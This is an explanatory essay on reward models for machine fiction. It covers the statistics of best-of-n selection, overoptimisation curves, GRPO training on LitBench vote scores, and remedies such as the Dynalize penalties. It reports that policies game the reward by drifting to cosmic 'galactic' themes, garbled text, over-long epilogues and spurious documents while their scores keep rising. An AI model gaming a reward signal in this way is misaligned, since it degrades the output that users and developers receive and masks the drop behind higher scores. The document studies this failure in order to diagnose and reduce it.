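Let quality mean the average reader's opinion of a story. Measure both quality and score in standard deviations from the generator's average for the prompt, and suppose that the two follow a joint normal distribution (a pair of linked bell curves) with correlation ρ. A story whose score is s standard deviations above average is then, on average, ρ × s above average in quality. If m_n is the expected highest value among n draws from a bell curve, the winner's expected quality is

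gain = ρ × m_n

| Candidates (n) | m_n | Gain if ρ = 0.07 | Gain if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.16 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.23 | 1.62 |

Going from 16 candidates to 64 takes four times as much compute but increases the gain by only about a third. Improving the reward model can help more, because the gain is proportional to ρ, the correlation between the model's scores and the quality of the stories.

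The correlation between score and quality depends on the batch as well as on the reward model. Suppose a score equals quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.8, and quality among forum stories has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then 0.78. If one language model's drafts for a prompt vary only a quarter as much in quality and the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.30. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of 16 candidates falls from 1.38 to 0.13 on the forum's scale, because the score ranks the drafts less reliably and the drafts differ less in quality.

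The amount of preference data sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model reward optimisation as choosing among draws from a bell curve. They prove that the gain, in standard deviations, is at most

√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the returned texts have shifted from the generator's usual output. M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-n, K is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 for 16 candidates. This gives a bound of 1.92, and best-of-16 with perfect scoring already reaches 1.77. Since K grows roughly as ln n, ten times as much preference data supports at most about ten times as many candidates, which add only a small gain.

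Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on general chatbot prompts, not stories, using a large reward model in place of human judges. The formula fitted the results closely.

### What the reader study implies

The gain formula can turn the LitBench readers' 56.4% preference for the highest-scoring of 64 stories over the lowest-scoring one into a rough estimate of ρ. In the model above, the average difference in quality between those two stories is 2 × 2.34 × ρ, or 4.69ρ. When ρ is small, each story's quality varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 1. Let t be the standard deviation of reader noise, meaning how far one reader's opinion of a story strays from the average reader's. The chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring story is

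Φ(4.69ρ / √(2 + 2t²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. For this to equal 56.4%, the expression in brackets must be 0.161. With noiseless readers, ρ is therefore 0.161 × √2 / 4.69, or about 0.05.

| Reader noise (t) | Implied ρ | 95% interval for ρ | Gain from best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 1 (as large as the spread in quality) | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.18 | 0.16 |
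| 2 | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.30 | 0.36 |

The intervals assume 460 choices spread over 40 pairs. They are wide, and most include zero, because there are only 40 pairs and low reader noise would make results vary a lot between pairs.

These illustrative figures assume that score and quality are jointly normal and that ρ is the same for every prompt and at every score. They also assume that readers' errors are independent and equally large for all stories, and that the 64 stories are independent draws from a single source. Fein and colleagues used two generators, so part of the correlation could come from the score favouring the better generator.

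Better data could replace most of these assumptions. If several readers rated a random sample of stories from each batch, researchers could calculate ρ and the reader noise directly. The existing study could also narrow the estimate of the noise if the choices for each pair were available. If the noise is as large as the spread in quality, the share of readers preferring the higher-scoring story should have a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points across pairs. If the noise is three times as large, the standard deviation should be about 13 points.

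Whatever the amount of noise, the expression inside Φ halves when the best-scoring story competes with a random story instead of the worst-scoring one, because an average story's quality is halfway between the expected quality of the best- and worst-scoring ones. Readers would then prefer the best of 64 stories to a random one about 53% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting so small an advantage would require about 1,900 independent choices.

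### When more candidates make the choice worse

The highest-scoring of many generated stories may be very good, or it may be one that the reward model badly overrates. A larger batch gives more chances for a large error. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

In the model above, the winner's curse makes the score misleadingly high but never reverses the gain, because ρ × m_n keeps growing with n whenever ρ is above zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a similar result for a score that equals quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. In their experiments, however, quality rose and then fell. They used a large reward model as the measure of true quality and trained smaller ones to imitate it. For best-of-n, the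 gain followed

d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of K, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. They chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 candidates, and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. The gain peaks when d = α/(2β) and is back to zero when d is twice that. If it peaked at 16 candidates, for example, it would disappear at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues conclude that the reward models' errors can't all be independent noise of the kind in their proof.

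Adding candidates starts to make the chosen story worse when the highest-scoring texts are worse than those just below them. The winner of n candidates falls on average at the n/(n + 1) quantile of the score distribution, which is about the 94th percentile for 16 candidates and above the 98th for 64. As n grows, the winner's expected quality approaches that of the highest-scoring texts the generator can write. If those are worse than its average text, picking the top scorer eventually does worse than picking at random.

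*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n candidates, on 60,000 responses that a language model wrote to one summarisation prompt. The researchers set the score equal to true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. As n grew, the quality of the chosen response first rose and then fell. With errors in only the top 5%, a softer selection rule, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring response, produced 10% higher quality than best-of-n from about 50 candidates on. With 50 candidates, best-of-n picks a response from the faulty 5% about 92% of the time.

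Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways quality can change as the number of generated stories increases: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They claim that these are the only possibilities for any measure of quality, but this is true only if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. If quality rises, falls and rises again as the score increases, it can also change direction more than once as the number of stories increases.

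Wahi gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A generator has five possible outputs. The best has a quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.8, and makes up 16% of what the generator writes. Two others, which together make up only 4%, have qualities of 0.4 and 0.1 but scores of 0.92 and 1.0. The table is calculated from Wahi's figures.

| Candidates (n) | Average score of winner | Average quality of winner | Share of winners that are overrated outputs |
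|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 15% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 28% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 48% |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 93% |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | almost 100% |

The score increases with every row of the table, but quality peaks at eight candidates. With 256, the winner is worse on average than a random output. This reward model still puts the better of two random outputs of different kinds first 94% of the time. The overrated outputs are so rare that a test of pairwise accuracy would hardly reveal the fault.

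No one has shown that this happens to a vote-trained reward model choosing among 64 stories. The LitBench reader study could not have detected it, since the highest-scoring story could be better than the lowest-scoring one and still worse than most of those in between. A direct test would ask readers to compare the winners of batches of 4, 16 and 64 with each other and with a random story. Developers need an independent measure of quality to choose n, because adding stories to a batch never lowers its top score.

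### Selection tests with human rankings

Xia and colleagues tested selection with StoryReward, their pair of reward models trained on a mixture of human and machine stories. They took about 100 premises from MoPS, a public dataset, and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write 16 stories for each. Two people independently ranked the 16, and a senior annotator settled any differences. Each reward model then chose one story, and the model whose choice ranked higher won each head-to-head comparison. StoryReward chose the lower-ranked story in fewer than 30% of cases.

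The paper names only other reward models as StoryReward's opponents and doesn't mention a random choice. This makes the result hard to interpret, because several existing reward models did worse than guessing on the paper's benchmark, StoryRMB, and beating a poor selector doesn't show that selection helps. If the opponents' choices were as good as random ones, a 30% loss rate would imply a correlation of about 0.34 between StoryReward's scores and the annotators' rankings, much higher than the estimates for the LitBench model. If the opponents' choices were worse than random, the correlation could be lower.

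A random baseline would need no new annotation, because people have already ranked all 16 stories. A random choice has an average rank of 8.5, so comparing this with the average rank of each reward model's choices would show how much selection helped.

Xia and colleagues also ran a version with a language model as the judge instead of people. A smaller Llama model wrote 16 stories for each prompt in a public creative-writing test, and the judge rated the stories that each reward model selected. Stories selected by StoryReward's two versions averaged 2.72 and 2.51, while those selected by five other reward models averaged between 2.24 and 2.36. Again, there is no score for randomly chosen stories. The judge may also share StoryReward's preferences, since language models chose the preferred story in more than half of StoryReward's training pairs.

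Another of their analyses suggests that StoryReward may overrate stories with a few unusually short or long sentences. They measured the kurtosis of sentence lengths, which is high in such stories. On StoryRMB, the stories chosen by the better version of StoryReward averaged 1.006, compared with 0.900 for the stories labelled best. The whole difference must come from the sets StoryReward got wrong, because in the others it chose the story labelled best. Xia and colleagues suggest that it learned to treat this uneven rhythm as a sign of quality because its training data included human stories.

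Chakrabarty and colleagues included a random choice when they tested WQRM, their reward model trained on professional writers' edits. They started with 100 drafts by language models, covering fiction, non-fiction and marketing. Another model wrote 20 edited versions of each, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random remaining edit and the highest-scoring edit, and the methods did not tie overall.

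| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring edit | 1.58 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| Original draft | 2.26 |

Editing alone improved the average rank by 0.17, and choosing the highest-scoring edit improved it by another 0.51. The test probably understates the value of selection, because the worst edits had already been removed by score before one was chosen at random. The result shows that a reward model can pick out better machine prose when its training data contains machine prose and the judges are similar to the people whose preferences it was trained on. The LitBench model has neither advantage when it selects stories for general readers.

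## What happens when the score trains a story generator

Errors in the reward model's scores can build up when developers use the scores to train a story generator. After each adjustment, the generator, called the policy during training, writes a new batch of stories, and the reward model scores those too. An error that would affect one choice when selecting among drafts can therefore grow over hundreds of rounds of training.

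### Rewards relative to a group

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* to train a language model on mathematics. GRPO suits Bradley–Terry scores, which mean little on their own, because it needs only the differences between scores for the same prompt.

1. The policy writes a group of G rollouts for one prompt.
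2. The reward model scores each rollout.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

If r_i is the score of rollout i, its advantage is

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_G) / G

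and the weights move in the direction

A_1 g_1 + A_2 g_2 + … + A_G g_G

where g_i is the direction that would raise the probability of rollout i. The table shows an invented group of four for the prompt about a dragon who applies for a job at a bank. The average score is 2.1.

| Rollout | Score | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the bank turns out to serve a galactic empire | 3.1 | +1.0 | much more likely |
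| B: the dragon jokes its way through a failed interview | 2.4 | +0.3 | slightly more likely |
| C: the dragon gets the job and learns to trust people | 1.9 | −0.2 | slightly less likely |
| D: the story stops in the middle of a scene | 1.0 | −1.1 | much less likely |

After this update, the policy is slightly more likely to put a galactic empire in its next story, even if readers would have preferred B. Every word in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training reinforces A's opening joke, empire and stray comma equally, regardless of which part earned the score. The effects of accidental features average out over many groups, but a feature that regularly accompanies high scores becomes more common, whether or not it causes them.

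Shao and colleagues also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is 0.76 in the example, so A's advantage becomes 1.31. The division matters most when the scores are close together. Four drafts that score 2.11, 2.10, 2.10 and 2.09 have advantages of +0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01, but after division the first and last become +1.41 and −1.41. A difference of a hundredth of a point, which is probably noise, then moves the policy more than the gap between the galactic empire and the failed interview did. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert describes this bias for questions with right and wrong answers, where it gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. A language model's stories for the same prompt tend to be alike, so the problem could be common in fiction.

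Without the division, near-identical scores hardly change the policy. Rajendhran and colleagues warn that rollouts in open-ended writing can receive increasingly similar scores, which slows or stalls learning.

### How the rollouts leave the voted stories behind

The effect of many small updates is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose 1% of the policy's stories have the feature at the start of training, so the odds are 1 to 99, and each training step multiplies those odds by 1.05.

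| Training step | Share of stories with the feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 200 | 99% |

Real training is less regular, since the push on a feature varies from step to step. But it still differs greatly from best-of-16 selection, which could return a story with this feature at most 15% of the time.

Gao and colleagues measured the same contrast with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the initial and the optimised policy. In their reinforcement learning runs without a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This is far faster than it grows with n in selection, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

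A reward model trained on votes for forum stories is already scoring unfamiliar text at step 0, and training moves the generator's stories even further from the forum stories. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the general pattern. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality, but strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Shao and colleagues had the same concern about their own method and proposed periodically retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, with a tenth of the data coming from earlier rounds.

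LitBench, for example, balances length only for stories of up to about 1,500 words. This gives the reward model no information about a 2,500-word story, which a policy can easily write.

Distance from the starting point is not the whole explanation, though. Wahi points out that a policy can move far in directions where the reward model stays accurate. And if 5% of a model's first drafts already end with a moral that the reward model overrates, training can go wrong by making those endings more common, just as selection can by picking them.

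### Overoptimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues gave the best-known account of how quality changes as training continues. They used the same large and small reward models as in their best-of-n experiments, but trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on each small model's score. The small models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters and had learned from 90,000 comparisons.

As with best-of-n, quality rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gain in quality followed

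d × (α − β ln d)

where d is again the square root of the divergence, and α and β are new constants. Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain is back to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far from the start. If the divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, d grows in proportion to the steps, so a run that peaked at step 60 would have lost its whole gain by about step 163. The formula doesn't hold close to the starting point, where it predicts an infinitely steep rise, so this is only a rough guide.

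Several other results are relevant to fiction. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved final quality, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat guessing. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, so a stronger generator was no more prone to the problem. A penalty on divergence from the initial policy acted like stopping early and did not improve quality at a given distance.

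The set-up was also easier for the reward models than story training is. The small reward models were trained on pairs of texts written by the policy itself, and quality still eventually fell. The LitBench reward model was not trained on any text by the policy it is used to train. But the experiment used GPT-3 models, general instructions and a reward model as the judge, so developers can't use its curves to predict the step at which a particular story generator will peak.

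Developers can also skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted the results of this method, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

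Aouad and colleagues' bound on the gain from a given amount of preference data suggests a stopping point. Once the divergence reaches ln(1 + 2pM), further movement can't raise the bound, and they warn that it risks overoptimisation. LitBench has 43,827 training pairs on 12,414 prompts, about 3.5 per prompt. If the pairs for one prompt gave the reward model no information about other prompts, the limit would be about 2.1, which selection from 21 candidates already reaches. If every pair were informative about every prompt, the limit would be about 11.4, which would take selection from more than 200,000 candidates. The actual limit is somewhere between these, and the range is too wide to show a developer when to stop.

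### Training on LitBench scores alone

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* trained language models on clinical counselling and creative writing. For creative writing, it started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which its maker had already post-trained. The reward was the score of LitBench's 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model, which was trained entirely on votes on human stories, and the prompts were the 12,414 in LitBench's training set.

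Training ran for 200 steps, and in each step the policy wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, or 512 stories. The run used about 102,400 stories and at most about half of the prompts. Each story's advantage was the difference between its score and the group average, without dividing by the standard deviation. The loss also included a term that discourages the policy from changing its output distribution too fast.

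EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a public benchmark, provided an independent measure of quality. The policy writes 96 stories, three for each of 32 prompts, and a language model, here GLM 5.2, scores each story from 0 to 20 on 22 criteria. Nine criteria are faults, so the benchmark inverts their scores. The final score is the average, rescaled to 0 to 100.

The reward model's score rose steadily throughout training, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9, averaged 56.0 over the checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) from step 150 to step 200, and ended at 54.8. The researchers write that quality "keeps improving for much longer" with their remedy, which implies that the reward alone also improved it for a time. They show the starting score only on a chart, so it is hard to tell how large the early gain was, and whether the final policy was worse than the original Qwen model or only worse than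 its own best checkpoint.

The fall of 4.1 points from the peak probably overstates the decline, because the highest of several noisy measurements is likely to be too high by chance. If the scores of the 96 stories have a standard deviation of 10 points, each checkpoint's average has a standard error of about 1 point, and the best of ten equally good checkpoints would score about 1.5 points too high. The paper gives no error bars for this benchmark and reports only one run of each kind. Some decline is still likely, since the counselling run also peaked and then declined.

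The judge is also a source of doubt, because GLM 5.2 is a language model and its standards differ from the forum's. A saga about saving the universe might well win votes on r/WritingPrompts but lose points on a benchmark that favors restraint. In that case, part of the fall would come from the difference in standards, and the reward model would be predicting the forum's votes correctly.

### One theme for every prompt

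At the end of reward-only training, almost all the stories the policy wrote for 971 prompts from LitBench's test set contained the word "galactic", although the prompts ask for all sorts of stories and the policy had not trained on any of them. This word count does not depend on a judge. It is the strongest evidence in the study that the training went wrong, because even a reader who loves space opera would not want space opera in reply to every request.

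The researchers don't explain why the policy settled on this word. The features that Fein and colleagues extracted from the votes would not have predicted it, since extended world-building counted against a story. The reward model may have learned to reward high stakes from forum stories, few of which were on a galactic scale, or the word may have accompanied high scores by accident early on and then spread. Scoring the same story with and without its galactic setting would help distinguish these explanations.

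The reward model could not have corrected the repetition, because it scores each story separately. Group comparison also stops helping once a feature becomes common enough. When 50% of the stories contain "galactic", almost every group of 16 includes some that don't, and the algorithm can compare the two kinds. When 95% contain it, about 44% of groups consist entirely of stories with the word, and at 99%, about 85% do. In those groups the word's effect on the score cancels out, so training doesn't push the policy away from using it.

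The benchmark probably understates the harm, because GLM 5.2 also scores one story at a time.

The policy also reasons in writing before each story. The share of these reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the source of the prompts, rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scores the reasoning. The researchers' explanation is that training can reinforce reasoning patterns that lead to high-scoring stories, because the story follows from the reasoning. Naming the forum may lead to a story in the forum's style, which the reward model was trained to prefer. If so, the change is a sign that training successfully optimised for the forum's taste, and not necessarily a fault. But it makes the traces less useful as a record of how the policy approached each prompt.

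### Penalties written during training

The remedy, which the researchers call Dynalize, keeps the vote-trained reward and subtracts something for each bad habit that appears during training.

1. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 groups, with their reward scores and a label that shows whether each had a positive or negative advantage.
2. It looks for faults that the reward model seems to be rewarding and describes each one as a penalty that a judge can check in a single story. A fault must appear in at least two groups.
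3. A second pass discards penalties that duplicate an existing one. Each cycle adds at most one new penalty to the active list.
4. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every rollout against the active list. The training reward is the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty that applies.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled rollouts in a step triggers it. It can return later.

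In the dragon example, rollout A might trigger two penalties, for its cosmic stakes and its length. Its reward falls from 3.1 to 2.1, and the group average falls to 1.85. A's advantage drops from +1.0 to +0.25, while B's rises from +0.3 to +0.55, so training now reinforces the failed interview most strongly. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a story that was evenly matched with another is expected to lose to it 62% of the time after a penalty of 0.5.

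Subtracting a penalty, like the reward itself, can't correct a fault that every rollout in a group shares. If all four rollouts trigger the same penalty, each loses 0.5, the group average also falls by 0.5, and every advantage stays the same. It therefore matters that the proposer finds a habit before it becomes universal. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew with Dynalize, as it did without it, until a penalty explicitly covered the habit.

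In the creative writing run, Dynalize accepted 15 different penalties. The table shows nine of them, in shortened form.

| Added at step | Penalty | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Circular pseudo-profound dialogue | Dramatic lines that contradict each other or go round in circles |
| 15 | Garbled fragments | Stray foreign characters, malformed words or broken phrases in mid-sentence |
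| 25, 45 | Excessive length | More than 2,000 or 2,500 words, with extra epilogues or episodes |
| 40 | Cosmic-scale power creep | Stakes that grow to planetary or metaphysical size without cause |
| 50 | Over-extended epilogue | Paragraphs of sentimental summary after the story has ended |
| 55 | Dialogue as philosophical treatise | Characters who lecture each other at length |
| 95 | Instant conversion | An opponent who gives up a position after one short speech |
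| 135 | Hidden heroism | A late twist which reveals that a guilty act secretly saved lives |
| 175 | Spurious documents | System logs, ledgers or classified files in the middle of the prose |

The researchers told GLM 5.2 to report only faults in the higher-scoring stories. If it did so, the reward model was favouring some stories with garbled text by step 15. That is plausible, because hardly any story with 10 upvotes contains garbled text, and StoryER, trained on votes alone, was similarly poor at detecting incoherence. Most of the other penalties concern story structure, and several describe the tidy, explanatory endings that *StoryScope* found typical of machine fiction.

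The paper shows how often each story penalty applied as colours on a chart, and gives figures in the text only for counselling. In counselling, more than 90% of replies from the reward-only policy triggered at least one of the penalties Dynalize discovered. Those replies triggered more than four penalties on average, compared with fewer than two for replies from the policy trained with Dynalize.

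The results for creative writing favour the penalties at every stage.

| Training reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Average reward model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model and penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The reward model and the benchmark rank the policies differently. The reward-only stories scored 1.26 higher on the reward model, which corresponds to a 78% chance that forum readers would prefer the reward-only story, if the formula still held for these texts. They scored 4.8 points lower on the benchmark. Penalties slowed the decline but did not clearly end it. The policy trained with Dynalize also finished 1.6 points below its peak, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

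It is uncertain how much of the 4.8 points would hold up with human readers, because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark. If it marks down long epilogues, it will write a penalty against them and then give higher scores to stories without them. For counselling, the researchers checked for this by having two other language models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate the same conversations, and all three models put the Dynalize policy ahead by a similar margin. They didn't run this check for stories, and no people rated the output of either task. Using GLM 5.2 for both jobs can't explain the fall in the reward-only run, which used no penalties, or the spread of "galactic".

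Penalties can also create a new shortcut. Rajendhran and colleagues used a rubric that subtracts points for faults. Very short stories received inflated scores because they had fewer sentences that could contain faults, so the researchers had to scale down the reward for short outputs. The Dynalize paper doesn't report how long the final stories were.

A reader study would be more informative than another automatic judge. People could compare stories written for the same prompts by the original Qwen model, the best and last reward-only checkpoints, and the last Dynalize checkpoint. Some readers should each see many stories from one policy, so that they can penalize it for repeating themes.

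### Retraining the reward model

Dynalize produces a list of faults and thousands of examples of them, which could then be used to teach the reward model to avoid those faults. The researchers tried this only for counselling, where they had their own reward model, trained on the judgements of clinical psychologists. They did not retrain the LitBench model, so the result is indirect evidence about stories.

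They paired good and faulty replies to the same conversation. A good reply triggered no penalty and had a reward score in the top quarter, while a faulty one triggered at least one penalty. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so. They then trained a fresh policy on the new reward model's score.

The benchmark score for counselling rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. Dynalize found mostly different faults when the researchers ran it with the new reward model. The old reward model picked the preferred reply in 78.48% of held-out test pairs and the new one in 78.61%, so this test did not reveal that the two had different weaknesses, or that a policy would exploit both.

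The researchers conclude that a policy is likely to find new ways to exploit a corrected reward model. The experiment supports this for one round of one kind of retraining. The repair may have been limited because the good replies all had to score highly under the old reward model. Any fault that the old model overrated and the list of penalties missed would have entered the new training data as a mark of quality. The labels also came from a language-model judge and a set of rules, not from psychologists reading the new replies.

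Retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements could do better. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to a policy that travels the same total distance in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. Under simplifying assumptions, the final quality increases by β × d × ln k, so four stages would gain twice as much as two. They did not test this prediction. For stories, it would mean asking readers to vote on the policy's latest output several times during training, which costs far more than using existing votes.

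### Runs with related rewards

The Dynalize experiment appears to be the only published one in which votes on human stories supplied the whole reward for training a story generator. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses votes to select its example stories, 25,000 high-scoring responses from WritingPrompts. The judgements for its reinforcement learning come from a Gemini model prompted to choose the better of two stories. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a generative reward model to explain its choice between two continuations of a story, then uses that model to guide the generator.

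*RLMR* (2025) has the closest comparison. It trained one version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters using GRPO on only the score of a writing reward model, and another version on only automatic checks of whether the text obeyed the instructions. People labelled the reward model's preference pairs directly, so the labels didn't depend on forum votes. The first version did better on one measure of writing quality, 7.05 against 5.73, but followed instructions in 68.4% of cases on one benchmark, against 83.9% for the second. The gap on another instruction benchmark was much smaller, 80.4% against 82.8%. A model trained on a score for good writing can thus neglect the request, which is a milder form of what happened when almost every prompt led to a galaxy.

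## Repairs that have been tried

Dynalize's penalties change the reward during training but leave the vote-trained reward model unchanged. Other researchers have changed the scorer, either by training it on different pairs or by replacing it with a model that reasons or follows a rubric. One project used well-liked forum stories as examples for the generator to imitate. None of these projects compares its method directly with a reward model trained only on votes, so it is easier to see how well each method works than how much it improves on that model.

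### Adding machine stories to the training pairs

The LitBench training pairs contain almost no machine-written prose, so the obvious repair is to add some. Xia and colleagues did this for StoryReward, which they trained on roughly 100,000 pairs (their table lists 93,729). Only about 6,000 of those pairs compare two human stories by how many readers they had.

The 6,000 pairs come from the Chinese website Douban. Xia and colleagues paired stories that shared a genre label or an author's column. GPT-4o then used the titles and abstracts to write a premise that could have led to both stories. A reader count is a weaker signal than LitBench's votes, because it includes people who opened a story and disliked it. The researchers removed pairs with very few readers but describe no correction for posting date or length.

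In about 30,000 other pairs, a human story is labelled better than a language model's rewrite of it. The researchers wanted the rewrites to be worse, with muddled motives, broken causality or simplified language. However, several of their published prompts ask for improvements. One tells the model to make plain narration "more evocative, poetic, and rhythmical", and another asks it to add inner conflict. These pairs teach the reward model that machine embellishment is worse than the human original. Votes on human stories could hardly teach it that. The researchers also assume that the embellished version is always worse, which Xia and colleagues checked on 20 samples.

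About 10,000 pairs compare two stories written by language models, so the reward model can't separate them by recognising machine prose. In the published prompts, one model gets a title and the opening of a human story, and the other gets only the title. The story written from the human opening is labelled as better, again after a check of 20 pairs.

Xia and colleagues chose this roundabout method because a simpler one had failed. They first trained a reward model on pairs in which a human story was always marked as better than a machine story. It scored below 30% on StoryRMB, where guessing gives 25%. They suggest that human and machine stories differ so much on the surface that the model learned shortcuts instead of quality.

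The shortcut must have been narrower than a general ability to recognise human prose. The human story is the right answer in 509 of StoryRMB's 1,133 sets, so a model that always recognised it and guessed on the other sets would score about 59%. The model may instead have learned a difference in length or formatting that separated the two groups in training but not in the benchmark.

### What each kind of pair adds

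To test each kind of training pair, Xia and colleagues replaced it with the same number of simpler pairs and retrained the better version of StoryReward. In the simpler pairs, a larger language model's story is automatically preferred to a smaller model's. The last column of the table shows the average, recalculated from their published accuracies for each of five story qualities and weighted by the number of sets.

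| Pairs removed | Number of pairs | Published accuracy | Recalculated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Human stories ranked by readers | about 6,000 | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| Guided and unguided machine stories | about 10,000 | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| Human stories and their rewrites | about 30,000 | 69.9% | 69.4% |

With 1,133 sets, chance can move an accuracy near 75% by about 2.5 points in either direction. Only removing the rewrites clearly mattered, and they were also the most numerous of the three. The reader-ranked pairs, the only ones that resemble LitBench's, made little or no difference. Votes could still be useful, because these 6,000 pairs were a small part of the training data and were ranked by reader counts rather than votes.

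StoryReward lags on the sets in which language models wrote all four stories, which is the kind of comparison developers most need help with. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that picking the best of several good, similar machine stories remains hard. StoryReward's lead over other systems comes more from the sets that include a human story.

Another risk is that StoryReward gives higher scores to stories with uneven sentence lengths. A generator trained on those scores might raise its scores by scattering one-word sentences through a story.

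### Learning from edits of machine drafts

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a reward model, WQRM, on paragraphs by language models paired with versions edited by professional writers. Their dataset, LAMP, contains 1,282 such pairs, with original paragraphs of 150 to 400 words and a quality score from 1 to 10 for each version. The edited version always counts as better, so the faults of machine prose are in the rejected texts. In the simplified reward model described earlier, the update lowers the weight of a stock phrase that a writer deletes, because the phrase appears only in the rejected text.

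The training set has only 1,000 paragraph pairs. To get more from it, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and also trained some versions to predict the quality score of a single paragraph. They built these versions on both ModernBERT-Large, a compact model that processes text but doesn't generate it, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For some of the Llama versions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote reasons for each preference, modelled on five examples from two professional writers.

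The best version reached 74% on the Writing Quality Benchmark, while prompted language models scored close to 50%. The gain is probably uneven across the benchmark's five sets. None of the 17 systems compared exceeded 59.6% on the LM Arena set, so to reach 74% overall, the best version must have averaged about 78% or more on the other four, which mostly involve texts that people wrote or edited.

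WQRM also agreed with nine experienced writers on 66% of preferences between versions of a paragraph, and on 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. It was trained to predict this kind of judgement, but it did no better than guessing on the whole stories in StoryRMB. Edits to a paragraph can teach a reward model to penalise a cliché or a needless explanation, but they contain little information about whether a plot is coherent.

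### Mixing votes with other preferences

For *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues trained generative reward models on 60,000 pairs, 6,000 of them from LitBench. The rest covered general assistance, mathematics, code, safety and following instructions. For 12,000 pairs, people had also written down why they preferred one answer.

*EnGRICH* learns from those written reasons which key points a critique should make. If a critique gets m points right, omits u and gets e wrong, its score is

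2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. A critique that picks the wrong winner gets no reward, even if its points are right.

The table combines Li and colleagues' results for Gemma 3, on LitBench's forum stories and on LM Arena, with Fein and colleagues' results for the LitBench reward model.

| Reward model | LitBench: people wrote both texts | LM Arena: language models wrote both |
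|---|---|---|
| LitBench Bradley–Terry model | 78% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 3 before training | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemma 3, trained directly on preferred and rejected texts | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3, rewarded only for correct verdicts | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 3, *EnGRICH* | 69.6% | 65.2% |

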